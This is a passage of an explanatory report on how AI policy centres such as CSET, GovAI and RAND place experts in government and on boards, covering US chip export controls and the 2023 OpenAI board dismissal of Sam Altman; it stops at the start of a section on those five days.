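# How university and government-linked AI policy centres supply experts to boards and regulators

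## What these centres are and how their people reach decision-makers

An AI policy centre is an organisation whose researchers study public questions about artificial intelligence and advise the people who decide them. Most of today's centres date from the late 2010s, when few officials and fewer company directors had reason to think about the subject. Like think tanks in other fields, they publish reports, brief officials and testify to legislatures. Their researchers and former fellows also now work in ministries, regulators and AI companies, and a few have sat on the boards that oversee those companies. The centres are small. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the best known, ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

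### Three kinds of centre

Some centres are part of a university. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, wants its staff to be "trusted advisors to national security policymakers". Its data scientists maintain nearly 60 datasets on emerging technology, and it translates foreign-language documents on AI into English, including for outsiders who ask.

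Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's website gives 2021 as the year it became an independent non-profit, but its annual report describes 2025 as its "first full year as an independent organization", with its first audit completed that year. GovAI probably left Oxford some years before it took charge of its own finances.

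RAND is a government-linked research organisation, meaning a body outside government that does much of its work under government contract. This American non-profit runs four federally funded research and development centres, one for the Department of Homeland Security and three for the defence department. The US has 41 such centres, which spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* from NCSES, the government's science statistics agency. That total includes the big weapons and physics laboratories, so it doesn't show the size of policy research. RAND says its choice of topics is "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", whereas GovAI's fellows choose their own research projects.

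Private foundations also fund government-linked bodies. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $2.5 million for its chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he put part of it into a technology policy training programme, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of several of these centres, including GovAI. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. It has funded work on AI safety since 2015.

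### Why governments and boards look outside

Government AI centres have trouble matching private-sector pay. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, makes most of its offers between £65,000 and £145,000. Its *Expression of Interest* for technical staff splits the top salary into a base of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395. In the US, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that people who can test AI models "easily" earn more in the private sector, as reported in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants them to come to government for "tours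 of duty". CAISI, the federal centre that would employ them, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, and the congressman sponsoring its bill thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year.

These centres can also lose candidates if they hire slowly. The Civil Service Commission, which polices fair and open hiring for British government jobs, explains in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that leading AI specialists expect to go from application to first day in about a week. The institute's parent department argued that the skills it needed "could not be found across government", so the Commission let the institute hire a limited number of people without open competition, provided each passed several technical and behavioural interviews. CAISI also recruits under a special authority, for occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates". The European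 Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has had more difficulty hiring. In autumn 2025 its hiring took several months and was open only to EU citizens, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

The subject is also new. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, changes faster than a civil service career does, and no ministry had a pool of staff who had spent ten years on it. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, calls expertise inside key institutions "uncomfortably scarce". One would expect him to think so, since GovAI trains people for those institutions, but official figures are consistent with his view. The UK Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) reports that 70% of government bodies answering an official survey saw difficulty in recruiting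 and keeping staff with AI skills as a barrier to adopting AI. About half the roles advertised in the civil service's 2024 digital and data campaigns went unfilled.

Those figures mostly cover staff who would help departments use AI. Those jobs are easier to fill than jobs judging whether a frontier model is dangerous, for which nobody seems to have a good count. Mian (2026), the top official in the UK technology department, wrote to the committee in July that digital staff make up about 5% of the civil service, against a target of 10% by 2030, and that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts".

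The usual argument for governments consulting policy centres, even though AI companies employ far more experts, is that companies have a stake in the rules. Centres have less of one, though their funders have views of their own. Centres such as GovAI mainly train analysts, while the people Kratsios finds hard to recruit are engineers who can test models.

A company already employs plenty of engineers, but its board lacks someone who understands AI risk and does not report to the chief executive. Researchers at policy centres fit that description, and companies already consult them. GovAI's staff, for example, comment on draft safety frameworks, the rules a company publishes on which model capabilities trigger which precautions.

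### Five routes

Some researchers leave a centre to take a job with a decision-making body. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, became the first member of the EU AI Office's safety unit this way. The process can be slow. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), candidates register in the EU's recruitment database, submit an expression of interest, and may then face a computer-based test and an interview. The contract lasts one year, can be extended up to six, and comes with conflict-of-interest rules. In the US, CAISI recruits must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year. Such rules respond to the "revolving door", the movement of people between government and the organisations it regulates or consults. Researchers also move from centres to companies, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic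 both hired from GovAI's 2025 fellows.

Some fellowships place experts with a host organisation and cover the cost. The Horizon Fellowship in the US is the clearest case. Applicants choose one of three tracks (executive branch, Congress or think tank), and fellows receive policy training and help in finding a host. According to the announcement that Rutgers posted for its students, the programme then funds them for one to two years of full-time work. The host therefore doesn't have to pay a salary. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship* (2026), junior fellows can go only to think tanks, but a senior level added in 2026, typically for people with at least 12 years' experience, lets fellows lead workstreams and advise senior decision-makers. Horizon also runs a faster scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people with government or policy experience.

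In a **secondment**, a centre lends a member of staff to another body for a fixed period. GovAI has lent people, part-time or full-time, to the UK technology department and to the OECD, the policy organisation of mostly rich countries, where two of them worked in the Strategic Foresight Unit. The host gets expertise without creating a permanent post, and the centre gets back someone who has seen how officials use a briefing. The arrangement is awkward because the person has two employers at once, and the host may be taking decisions that the centre hopes to influence. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists a similar option in the US government, "guest researcher arrangements", alongside ordinary hiring.

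Experts can advise decision-makers without changing jobs, either through a commissioned report or a drafting role. For a commissioned report, an official or a sponsor asks a question and the centre researches and answers it, but the sponsor need not act on the answer. RAND works this way for much of the US government. A drafting role brings the outsider closer to the final text. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the drafting. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, advised the AI Office on the law during the drafting.

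An expert from a centre can take a seat on a board or trust. Existing directors usually choose new ones, but some companies give part of that power to a trust, a separate body whose trustees can appoint directors. The new member typically keeps their job at the centre, attends meetings several times a year and votes. When voting, the member has a legal duty to the organisation the board governs, even if colleagues at the centre disagree.

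### What the receiving body can do

The same expert can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the new employer has the power to do.

Advisers can only recommend action. The EU has a scientific panel of independent experts who can alert the AI Office to a serious risk from a model, but the Office decides what happens next. The UK's AI Security Institute is in a similar position despite its size (about 250 people in August 2025). It tests some models before release and exists to put technical expertise "in the heart of government", but it is not a regulator, so it depends on companies to give it access and on ministers to take its advice.

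A regulator can compel. The AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence:

1. The Office demands documents, such as technical reports and summaries of training data.
2. If those are not enough, it evaluates the model itself or appoints experts from the scientific panel to do so, with access that can extend to source code.
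3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.

Fines back all of this up. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company that withholds information or refuses access risks up to 1% or €7.5 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph reckons that 3% would exceed €9 billion. (Christoph is himself a former GovAI researcher, which gives an idea of how small this world is.)

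The power to enforce the AI Act does not guarantee the staff to use it. The two enforcement units employ 71 people in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects about 40 more contract posts during 2027. One good hire can make a big difference in a team of that size, but the influence a single hire can have also worries people who fear regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the interests of those they were meant to govern.

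A board has narrower powers than a regulator and can use them much more quickly. It has no authority over other companies and cannot fine anyone, but it can vote to dismiss its own chief executive without an investigation or structured dialogue first, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023.

### Three claims about influence

Admirers and critics of these centres tend to conflate three claims: that someone moved from a centre to a board or regulator, that someone in power used a centre's advice, and that the move or advice changed a decision. Each claim needs its own evidence, which is easiest to find for the first and hardest for the third.

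Moves are easy to establish because employers announce them and people list them on their CVs. But a move doesn't show what someone works on, since a person can join a ministry and spend two years on unrelated work. In Brauner's case, only the move to the AI Office has been established so far.

Showing that advice was used requires some trace of it in the decision-maker's own work. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny, who ran RAND, told an internal meeting there in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. Matheny was praising his own organisation, but even if he was right in every detail, this would show only that officials had read RAND's work and drawn on it. They might have written the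 same controls without it.

The third claim depends on what would have happened without the person, the centre or the advice. Anderljung's role in the EU code is documented, but showing that he changed the code would require identifying a passage that would have read differently under another vice-chair. Such evidence is rare, and researchers have only rough methods for producing it. The third claim can also be true when the first is not, since a report by someone who never left a university can change a minister's mind. Each case below is therefore checked against all three claims separately.

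## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and US chip export controls

CSET has a stronger claim than most AI policy centres to have shaped a major government decision. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Several White House officials behind the rule had come from CSET, whose researchers had been studying the chip supply chain since 2019. But the first Trump administration had already used similar tools against Chinese companies, and other advisers were pushing for similar measures, so working out CSET's share of the influence takes some care.

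### A think tank for security officials

Georgetown opened CSET in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The grant created the country's largest centre on AI and policy, according to Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked in global health before moving into intelligence and running IARPA, the agency that funds research for US spy services. He had also co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 plan for AI research. While at CSET he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018.

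Matheny hired people whom security officials already knew. William Hannas had been a senior CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology. Michael Sulmeyer had directed plans for cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Dewey Murdick, CSET's first head of data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown professor who studied cybersecurity and statecraft. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy, where she had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI.

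Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the public write-up of the grant, lists preparing staff for "key roles within the policy community" among CSET's main goals. The CSET people who went into government two years later were fulfilling one of the grant's purposes.

In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it thought advice on such a speculative subject might be premature. It worried that CSET could do harm by drawing regulators to AI too early, and it said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It also thought that security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely.

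Matheny left for the White House in March 2021. That August, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million over three years. With an $8 million grant from January, that brought its grants to CSET to about $102 million in under three years.

### Data, translations and testimony

Toner said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that CSET has no tenure-track academics and does not publish in the usual journals. CSET's analysts use datasets on scientific papers, financial flows and job postings.

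In its work on the Chinese military, for example, CSET gathered nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contracts awarded by the People's Liberation Army and used its translators and data tools to identify the winners. These included the big state-owned arms makers, but also small new companies and universities with no tradition of defence work. CSET published the results in September 2025. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee, then gave the keynote at a CSET conference on the subject.

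CSET's translations are useful even to people who disagree with its policy views. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 documents into English, most of them Chinese, and published 192 of them. They included China's 14th Five-Year Plan and its industrial strategy, "Made in China 2025". Each translation comes with a synopsis, a description of the source and notes on terminology.

For 2023, CSET (2023) reported 63 full-time staff, more than 100 published analyses and over 600 "engagements with decision-makers". The engagements consisted of more than 300 briefings, more than 300 media interviews or quotations, and 8 testimonies, so about half were with journalists. The briefings averaged more than one per working day.

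Later figures are slightly lower or less exact. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists "hundreds of briefings" and over 80 pieces of analysis. Toner, who took over from Murdick as director in September 2025, put the staff at about 50 in an interview quoted in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*. She testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2024 and April 2026, and to a House subcommittee on trade secrets in between.

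CSET words its claims about its influence carefully. Its researchers Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong published a report in February 2023 on American investment in Chinese AI companies, and President Biden later signed an order restricting such investment. CSET says the order "ultimately reflected some of the same policies" that the report recommended. That is probably true, but the overlap doesn't show that the report influenced the order, and Washington had been debating investment limits before the report came out.

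### Who moved into government

According to CSET, by 2021 its former staff were working at the National Security Council (the president's foreign-policy staff), the White House science office and Congress. Other staff were serving as fellows in Congress and the executive branch while still employed at CSET.

Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. Those dates come from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), a hostile article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, gives his titles as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security and deputy director for national security at the science office. He then became chief executive of RAND.

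Buchanan followed Matheny from CSET. According to the records, Matheny hired him on secondment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month. By December 2024 Buchanan was leading AI policy from the office of the White House chief of staff, according to his introduction at an event held by CSIS (2024), a Washington think tank.

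Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, who had both co-authored CSET reports on chips, joined the Biden administration in 2021. Khan became director for technology and national security at the National Security Council that April, according to Jacobin. Chhabra also worked on technology policy there, and after leaving government he went to Anthropic to run its national security policy.

Weinstein and Sulmeyer, who are sometimes listed with these four, were not involved in the chip controls in the same way. Weinstein argued for a new export control regime in 2022, when she testified to a congressional commission on China as a CSET research fellow. She still held that post in February 2023, when she moderated a discussion with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, so she could have influenced the October 2022 rule only from outside government.

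Sulmeyer, a cyber security specialist, moved from the Pentagon to Harvard and then to CSET. He returned to the Pentagon under Biden as assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, and Georgetown then hired him as a professor from August 2025, according to The Hoya (2025), the university's student newspaper. CSET's *Our Team* now lists him as an affiliate. Nothing in that record connects him with the chip controls.

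### From supply-chain research to the October 2022 rule

CSET began in 2019 by asking what progress in AI depends on. One answer was computing power. Export controls can work only where buyers have no alternative supplier, so CSET's researchers looked for such points in the chip industry. Toner explained the reasoning to 80,000 Hours using the example of light bulbs. A country that cannot buy American light bulbs will buy someone else's, so banning their export achieves nothing.

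Chipmaking depends on a few suppliers at several points. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and most chip design software comes from American firms. CSET's researchers reasoned that without these tools, China would struggle to build its own chip industry and would stay dependent on American chips. They assumed that Chinese companies would keep buying those chips.

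CSET's Matheny urged the House Budget Committee in September 2020 to back controls on chipmaking equipment that were coordinated with other countries. Khan, also of CSET, made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021.

The US government had begun tightening these controls on its own. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies without a licence. This hurt Huawei less than officials had hoped, because suppliers argued that goods made outside the US weren't American exports. So in 2020 officials turned to the foreign direct product rule, an obscure provision that extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. They also added SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to the Entity List and pressed the Dutch to restrict sales of ASML's best machines.

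In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included Matheny, recommended export controls on China. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that Trump's officials had shown "we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

The most detailed available account of what happened next comes from The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. During the transition, Biden's team told the newcomers to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. The plan then expanded to cover AI chips, and to use the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from selling to China as well. Biden asked for the controls to stay narrow, and he had approved them by early 2022.

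Publishing the controls took most of another year. Officials were in slow negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies could otherwise replace American suppliers. Meanwhile Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was about to begin full production of its most powerful one, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises. A former official said that the exercises "clarified" the need to move quickly, though the controls were not a response to them. Later that month the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its two best AI chips to China.

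The full rule, published on 7 October, required American companies to get licences to sell China high-performance chips and the equipment to make them, and officials would refuse applications by default. "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it," said Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that oversees export controls. In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow.

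### How much of the rule was CSET's

CSET claims less influence than its critics attribute to it. In its 2023 annual report, it says it was the first to point out the importance of advanced chips to AI research and national security. It also says its work helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking, and "helped inform thinking across multiple administrations" on China's access to chipmaking equipment. It does not claim a similar role in the ban on chip exports. It says that when the government moved to control those exports, its researchers "pivoted" to studying whether China could rent the same chips through cloud services.

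Toner makes the same distinction. She told 80,000 Hours that CSET's research had focused on the equipment, for which she thinks the case is "really solid", and that the argument for controlling chips involves more trade-offs. This is fair about the early research, but CSET later joined the debate over chips. In a report on the Chinese military's purchases, CSET (2022) found that the military bought American-designed AI chips through intermediaries, including shell companies, and the report recommended new export controls on AI technologies. It was published around June 2022, months after Biden's approval, so it cannot have been the source of the chip ban.

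Gregory Allen of CSIS, who follows export controls closely, called CSET and NSCAI "the two most influential" outside institutions working on the policy. Allen told a CSIS audience in 2024 that he admires Buchanan's early papers, but he works for a competing think tank and has no obvious reason to flatter CSET. His statement is good evidence that officials used the centre's ideas. Matheny belonged to both institutions, so they were not independent of each other.

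Several former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as a key architect of the controls because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official said Chhabra's team took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". The news site Semafor used a similar phrase about Buchanan. Both men came from CSET, but a report on supply chains doesn't explain how to get four departments to cooperate.

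Without CSET, the US would probably still have imposed some controls on Chinese chipmaking. The legal method dated from 2020, a commission created by Congress was recommending controls, and Sullivan wanted them. It seems less likely that the rule would have been as broad, or come as early in Biden's term, without a group of officials who had already spent two years on the subject and knew one another. Matheny and Sulmeyer had government careers before CSET and might have returned anyway, whereas Buchanan was brought in by his former director.

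Jacobin goes much further, arguing that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future of humanity, had "a strong influence" on the rule from 2019 onwards. It shows that Matheny, Khan and others at CSET argued for controls early and often. But part of its case against Matheny is an inference from his job title that his work would have included advising on the controls.

CSET people also defended the controls after they were published. On 7 December 2022 CSET hosted Estevez for a discussion with Kevin Wolf, a CSET fellow who had held a senior export control post at Commerce under President Obama. Six days later Rasser and Wolf wrote in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) that the administration had been right about the scope, scale and timing of the controls, "despite some flaws".

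### Criticism of the controls

The rule drew some immediate objections. It covered "U.S. persons" as well as goods, and *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) described the choice some of them faced between their citizenship and their job. The three largest American makers of chip equipment argued that they would lose ground to foreign rivals that faced looser rules.

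Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that the controls opened an economic cold war that would hurt both countries for years, and calls this the most dangerous result of effective altruism's influence in Washington. China later retaliated by limiting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Toner replies that Beijing had assumed since at least 2015 that the US would cut it off, that the moves against Huawei and its competitor ZTE had confirmed this, and that China's first reaction in 2022 was mild. She accepts that the chip ban had some effect on relations but thinks the equipment controls had little. Her argument is stronger for the first year than for the later rounds, when each side was responding to the other.

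Her own criticisms are in some ways more damaging, because she agrees with much of the policy. She says the US never settled what the controls were for. Officials first cited Chinese weapons and human rights abuses, but drones and face-recognition cameras don't need data-centre chips. The stated aim then became slowing China's most advanced AI, a goal she thinks makes sense. Under the second Trump administration, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defined winning as a larger market share for American chips, and by that definition selling to China is a success.

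She also thinks the argument over chips drew attention away from the equipment controls, which officials then enforced loosely. The Wire China's reporting is consistent with this. One person familiar with the equipment makers' lobbying said the companies had persuaded many officials to settle for targeted limits, which let them "continue to do a ton of business in China".

The US had to keep revising its limits on chip exports. Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800 and H800, chips modified to comply with it, and the Commerce Department banned those a year later. Thea Kendler, who oversaw licensing at the bureau under Biden, said officials had done their best with information that kept changing. Her boss, Raimondo, had pressed allies to match the American rules, yet in December 2024 she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". In August 2025 the Trump administration reversed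 its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for a 15% share of the revenue.

That reversal shows that placing experts in government has limits as a way to influence policy. By then many of the specialists had left, which one former official compared to running a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists". The Wire China reports that the administration had gutted the National Security Council and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was dealing directly with the president.

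### Who advises CSET

People also move towards CSET. In October 2025 it launched an advisory board of six, and two of them stand out in this story.

One is Estevez, whose bureau issued the 2022 rule. According to his biography on the CSET website, he is now a senior adviser to the law firm Covington and other companies on subjects including export controls. CSET's researchers assess how well those controls work, and Estevez gave the keynote at its first spring symposium in 2025.

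The other is Joel Meyer, Anthropic's head of federal civilian business in its public sector team. He was previously a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, where he set up its first AI task force, and a director at the National Security Council. Anthropic has publicly supported the chip controls, and in 2025 it wrote to the Trump administration asking it to keep them.

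CSET's advisory board now includes a man who advises companies on export rules and an employee of an AI company that has lobbied to keep those rules, though advisory boards don't write reports and outside advisers who know the field are useful to any think tank. The rest of the board includes a partner at a venture capital firm, a managing director at a national security consultancy and an executive at IQT, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies.

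### One funder, and then several

The Washington Examiner's article makes the most specific charge about money. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's funds when Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House in early 2021. At about the same time, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. Matheny and Buchanan then worked on policies that Anthropic supports. Senator Ted Cruz had raised a broader concern in 2024, when he wrote to federal agencies that borrowed AI staff might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

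The dates count against part of this, because people at CSET were arguing for equipment controls in 2020, before Anthropic first raised money. The government reimbursed Buchanan's salary, and his CyberAI programme at CSET had its own $2 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation (*Georgetown University*, 2019). The article also says that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", but this seems to refer to the worldwide "AI diffusion" rule from Biden's last days in office, since parts of the 2022 controls remained after the rescission. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

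The funder's stated views also fit the rule poorly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy warned about officials who chase technological superiority for its own sake, but three weeks before the rule came out, Sullivan said that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible". If Open Philanthropy had been dictating policy, the policy would probably have been closer to its warning. The Examiner itself accepts that donors often give to people who already agree with them. A subtler dependence is still possible, because a centre with one large donor tends to hire people that donor finds sensible.

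CSET defends itself partly by pointing to its procedures. According to its *Funding Policy*, its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own staff, and it does not lobby for specific actions. Staff must declare outside interests, which CSET keeps in an internal register, and managers can take someone off a project or add a disclosure to a report. When the 2021 grant arrived, Murdick also argued that one large long-term gift leaves researchers freer than a string of small contracts with deadlines. This is a fair point, since a centre that depends on short contracts has to satisfy funders every few months. "We don't have an ideology when we start a piece," Murdick told Axios (2023), after a paper co-written by Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, caused friction with the company's chief executive.

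That claim is harder to accept in full, because a centre founded to study technology as a security problem already has a view about what matters.

CSET's other response was to find more donors, as it had promised in its 2023 report. CSET (2026) doesn't list Open Philanthropy among its 2025 donors. The largest donors that year, giving $1 million or more each, were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and the chairman of NSCAI, gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Apple gave less than $100,000, and Nvidia, whose chips the 2022 rule kept out of China, gave less than $15,000.

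CSET's cumulative donor list is less informative than it was in 2023, when Open Philanthropy was alone in a band of $100 million and above. The top band now starts at $10 million, so the list no longer shows that one donor gave at least ten times as much as any other.

CSET also sells memberships to companies, foundations and individuals through a scheme called CSET Forum. Members get early access to reports and invitations to meet the researchers, and those in the two highest tiers can request two or three private briefings.

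## Policy-centre figures on OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The four included Helen Toner of CSET and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur with ties to RAND and GovAI. Within five days Altman had his job back, and both women were leaving the board. Toner had a vote on who ran OpenAI while still working at CSET, whereas CSET's chip researchers could only advise the government until some of them went to work for it.

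### What the board could do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that planned to rely on donations. Computing power proved too expensive for that, and after co-founder Elon Musk left in 2018, the others set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but remained under the control of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI stated on its website that each director owed a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in another's interest) to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", according to New York Times passages reposted by the blog Really Duck Soup (2023).

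Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 but had no seat on the board, and no shareholder could vote a director out. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a nonprofit has no owners. He said that a nonprofit's directors oversee the people who manage it, and that one of their most important jobs is to choose the chief executive and judge that person's work (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

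A majority of OpenAI's directors could therefore dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval, but they had much less control over the information they received. McCauley testified that the structure relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, and the most senior of them was Altman, whom the board was supposed to judge.

Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, who was president and chairman of the board. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, came from outside. The board had once been larger, but its members had argued for over a year about who should replace departed colleagues, as the programmer Simon Willison noted when the New York Times reported the feud. A motion needed four votes, so the three outsiders couldn't remove Altman unless an insider joined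 them.

### How Toner and McCauley got their seats

McCauley joined the board in November 2018. She testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure because she thought it could resist pressure from investors. Press profiles from November 2023 describe her as an adjunct scientist at RAND and a member of GovAI's advisory board, on which Toner also sat. She had apparently started at RAND only that year, so that post cannot be why she became a director. She is better described as a technology entrepreneur who later became involved with policy centres.

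Toner came to the board more directly through the centres and their main funder. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, became a director. He left the board in 2021, shortly after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Toner joined the same year. She had come to CSET from Open Philanthropy, which still supplied nearly all of CSET's money. Between the two jobs, according to her Georgetown University profile, she lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as a research affiliate of GovAI.

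Toner's link to the funder doesn't show that the funder picked her. She explained her appointment in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview. She said she had several years' experience in AI policy when few people did, knew China and national security, and had taken seriously the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. In 2021 few people with informed views on AGI also knew how governments work, which was a good reason to appoint her and helps explain why OpenAI's outside directors came from such a small social world.

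### "Decoding Intentions"

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner. *Decoding Intentions* is mostly about how one government can tell whether another means what it says about AI. It suggests looking for costly signals, which are statements or actions that will harm the sender if it backs down. For example, others have more reason to believe a minister's promise of restraint if the minister lets foreign inspectors into a data centre than if the minister only makes the promise at a press conference, which gives up very little.

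CSET summarises four ways of making a signal costly:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment, such as a vote in an international body or a promise to test AI models, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by building facilities to test models.
- **Installment costs:** accepting a price that falls due later, such as continued checks on how a country uses its AI chips.
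- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something that may earn the money back over time, such as research into models that people can interpret.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these ideas to military AI, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies that release large language models. The last case study caused the trouble. In March 2023 OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. The three researchers thought the card had worked poorly as a signal of commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. In their terms, Anthropic paid installment costs, giving up future revenue to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's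 release seemed to have set off elsewhere.

The comparison is reasonable, but holding Claude back was costly only if Anthropic had a product ready that customers would have paid for. Outsiders can't easily check that, and the best evidence for it came from Anthropic.

Altman met Toner to complain about the paper a few weeks before his dismissal. He told colleagues in an email seen by the New York Times that he had reprimanded her. He said the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic work about how the public can judge the intentions of countries and companies.

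Altman and Toner both had a point. A director of an ordinary company who published a paper praising its main rival during a federal investigation would expect trouble. But OpenAI had said publicly that its directors served humanity, not its investors, and Toner was writing as a CSET researcher on the subject that had led to her appointment. Nobody seems to have agreed in advance what she could publish while on the board.

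Toner says that Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She also thinks the press made too much of the paper, because the directors were by then "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing him (interview quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Sutskever's testimony supports her on the timing, since he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The paper was probably not the cause of the dismissal, but Altman's response to it gave the directors another reason to distrust him.

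### Five days in November

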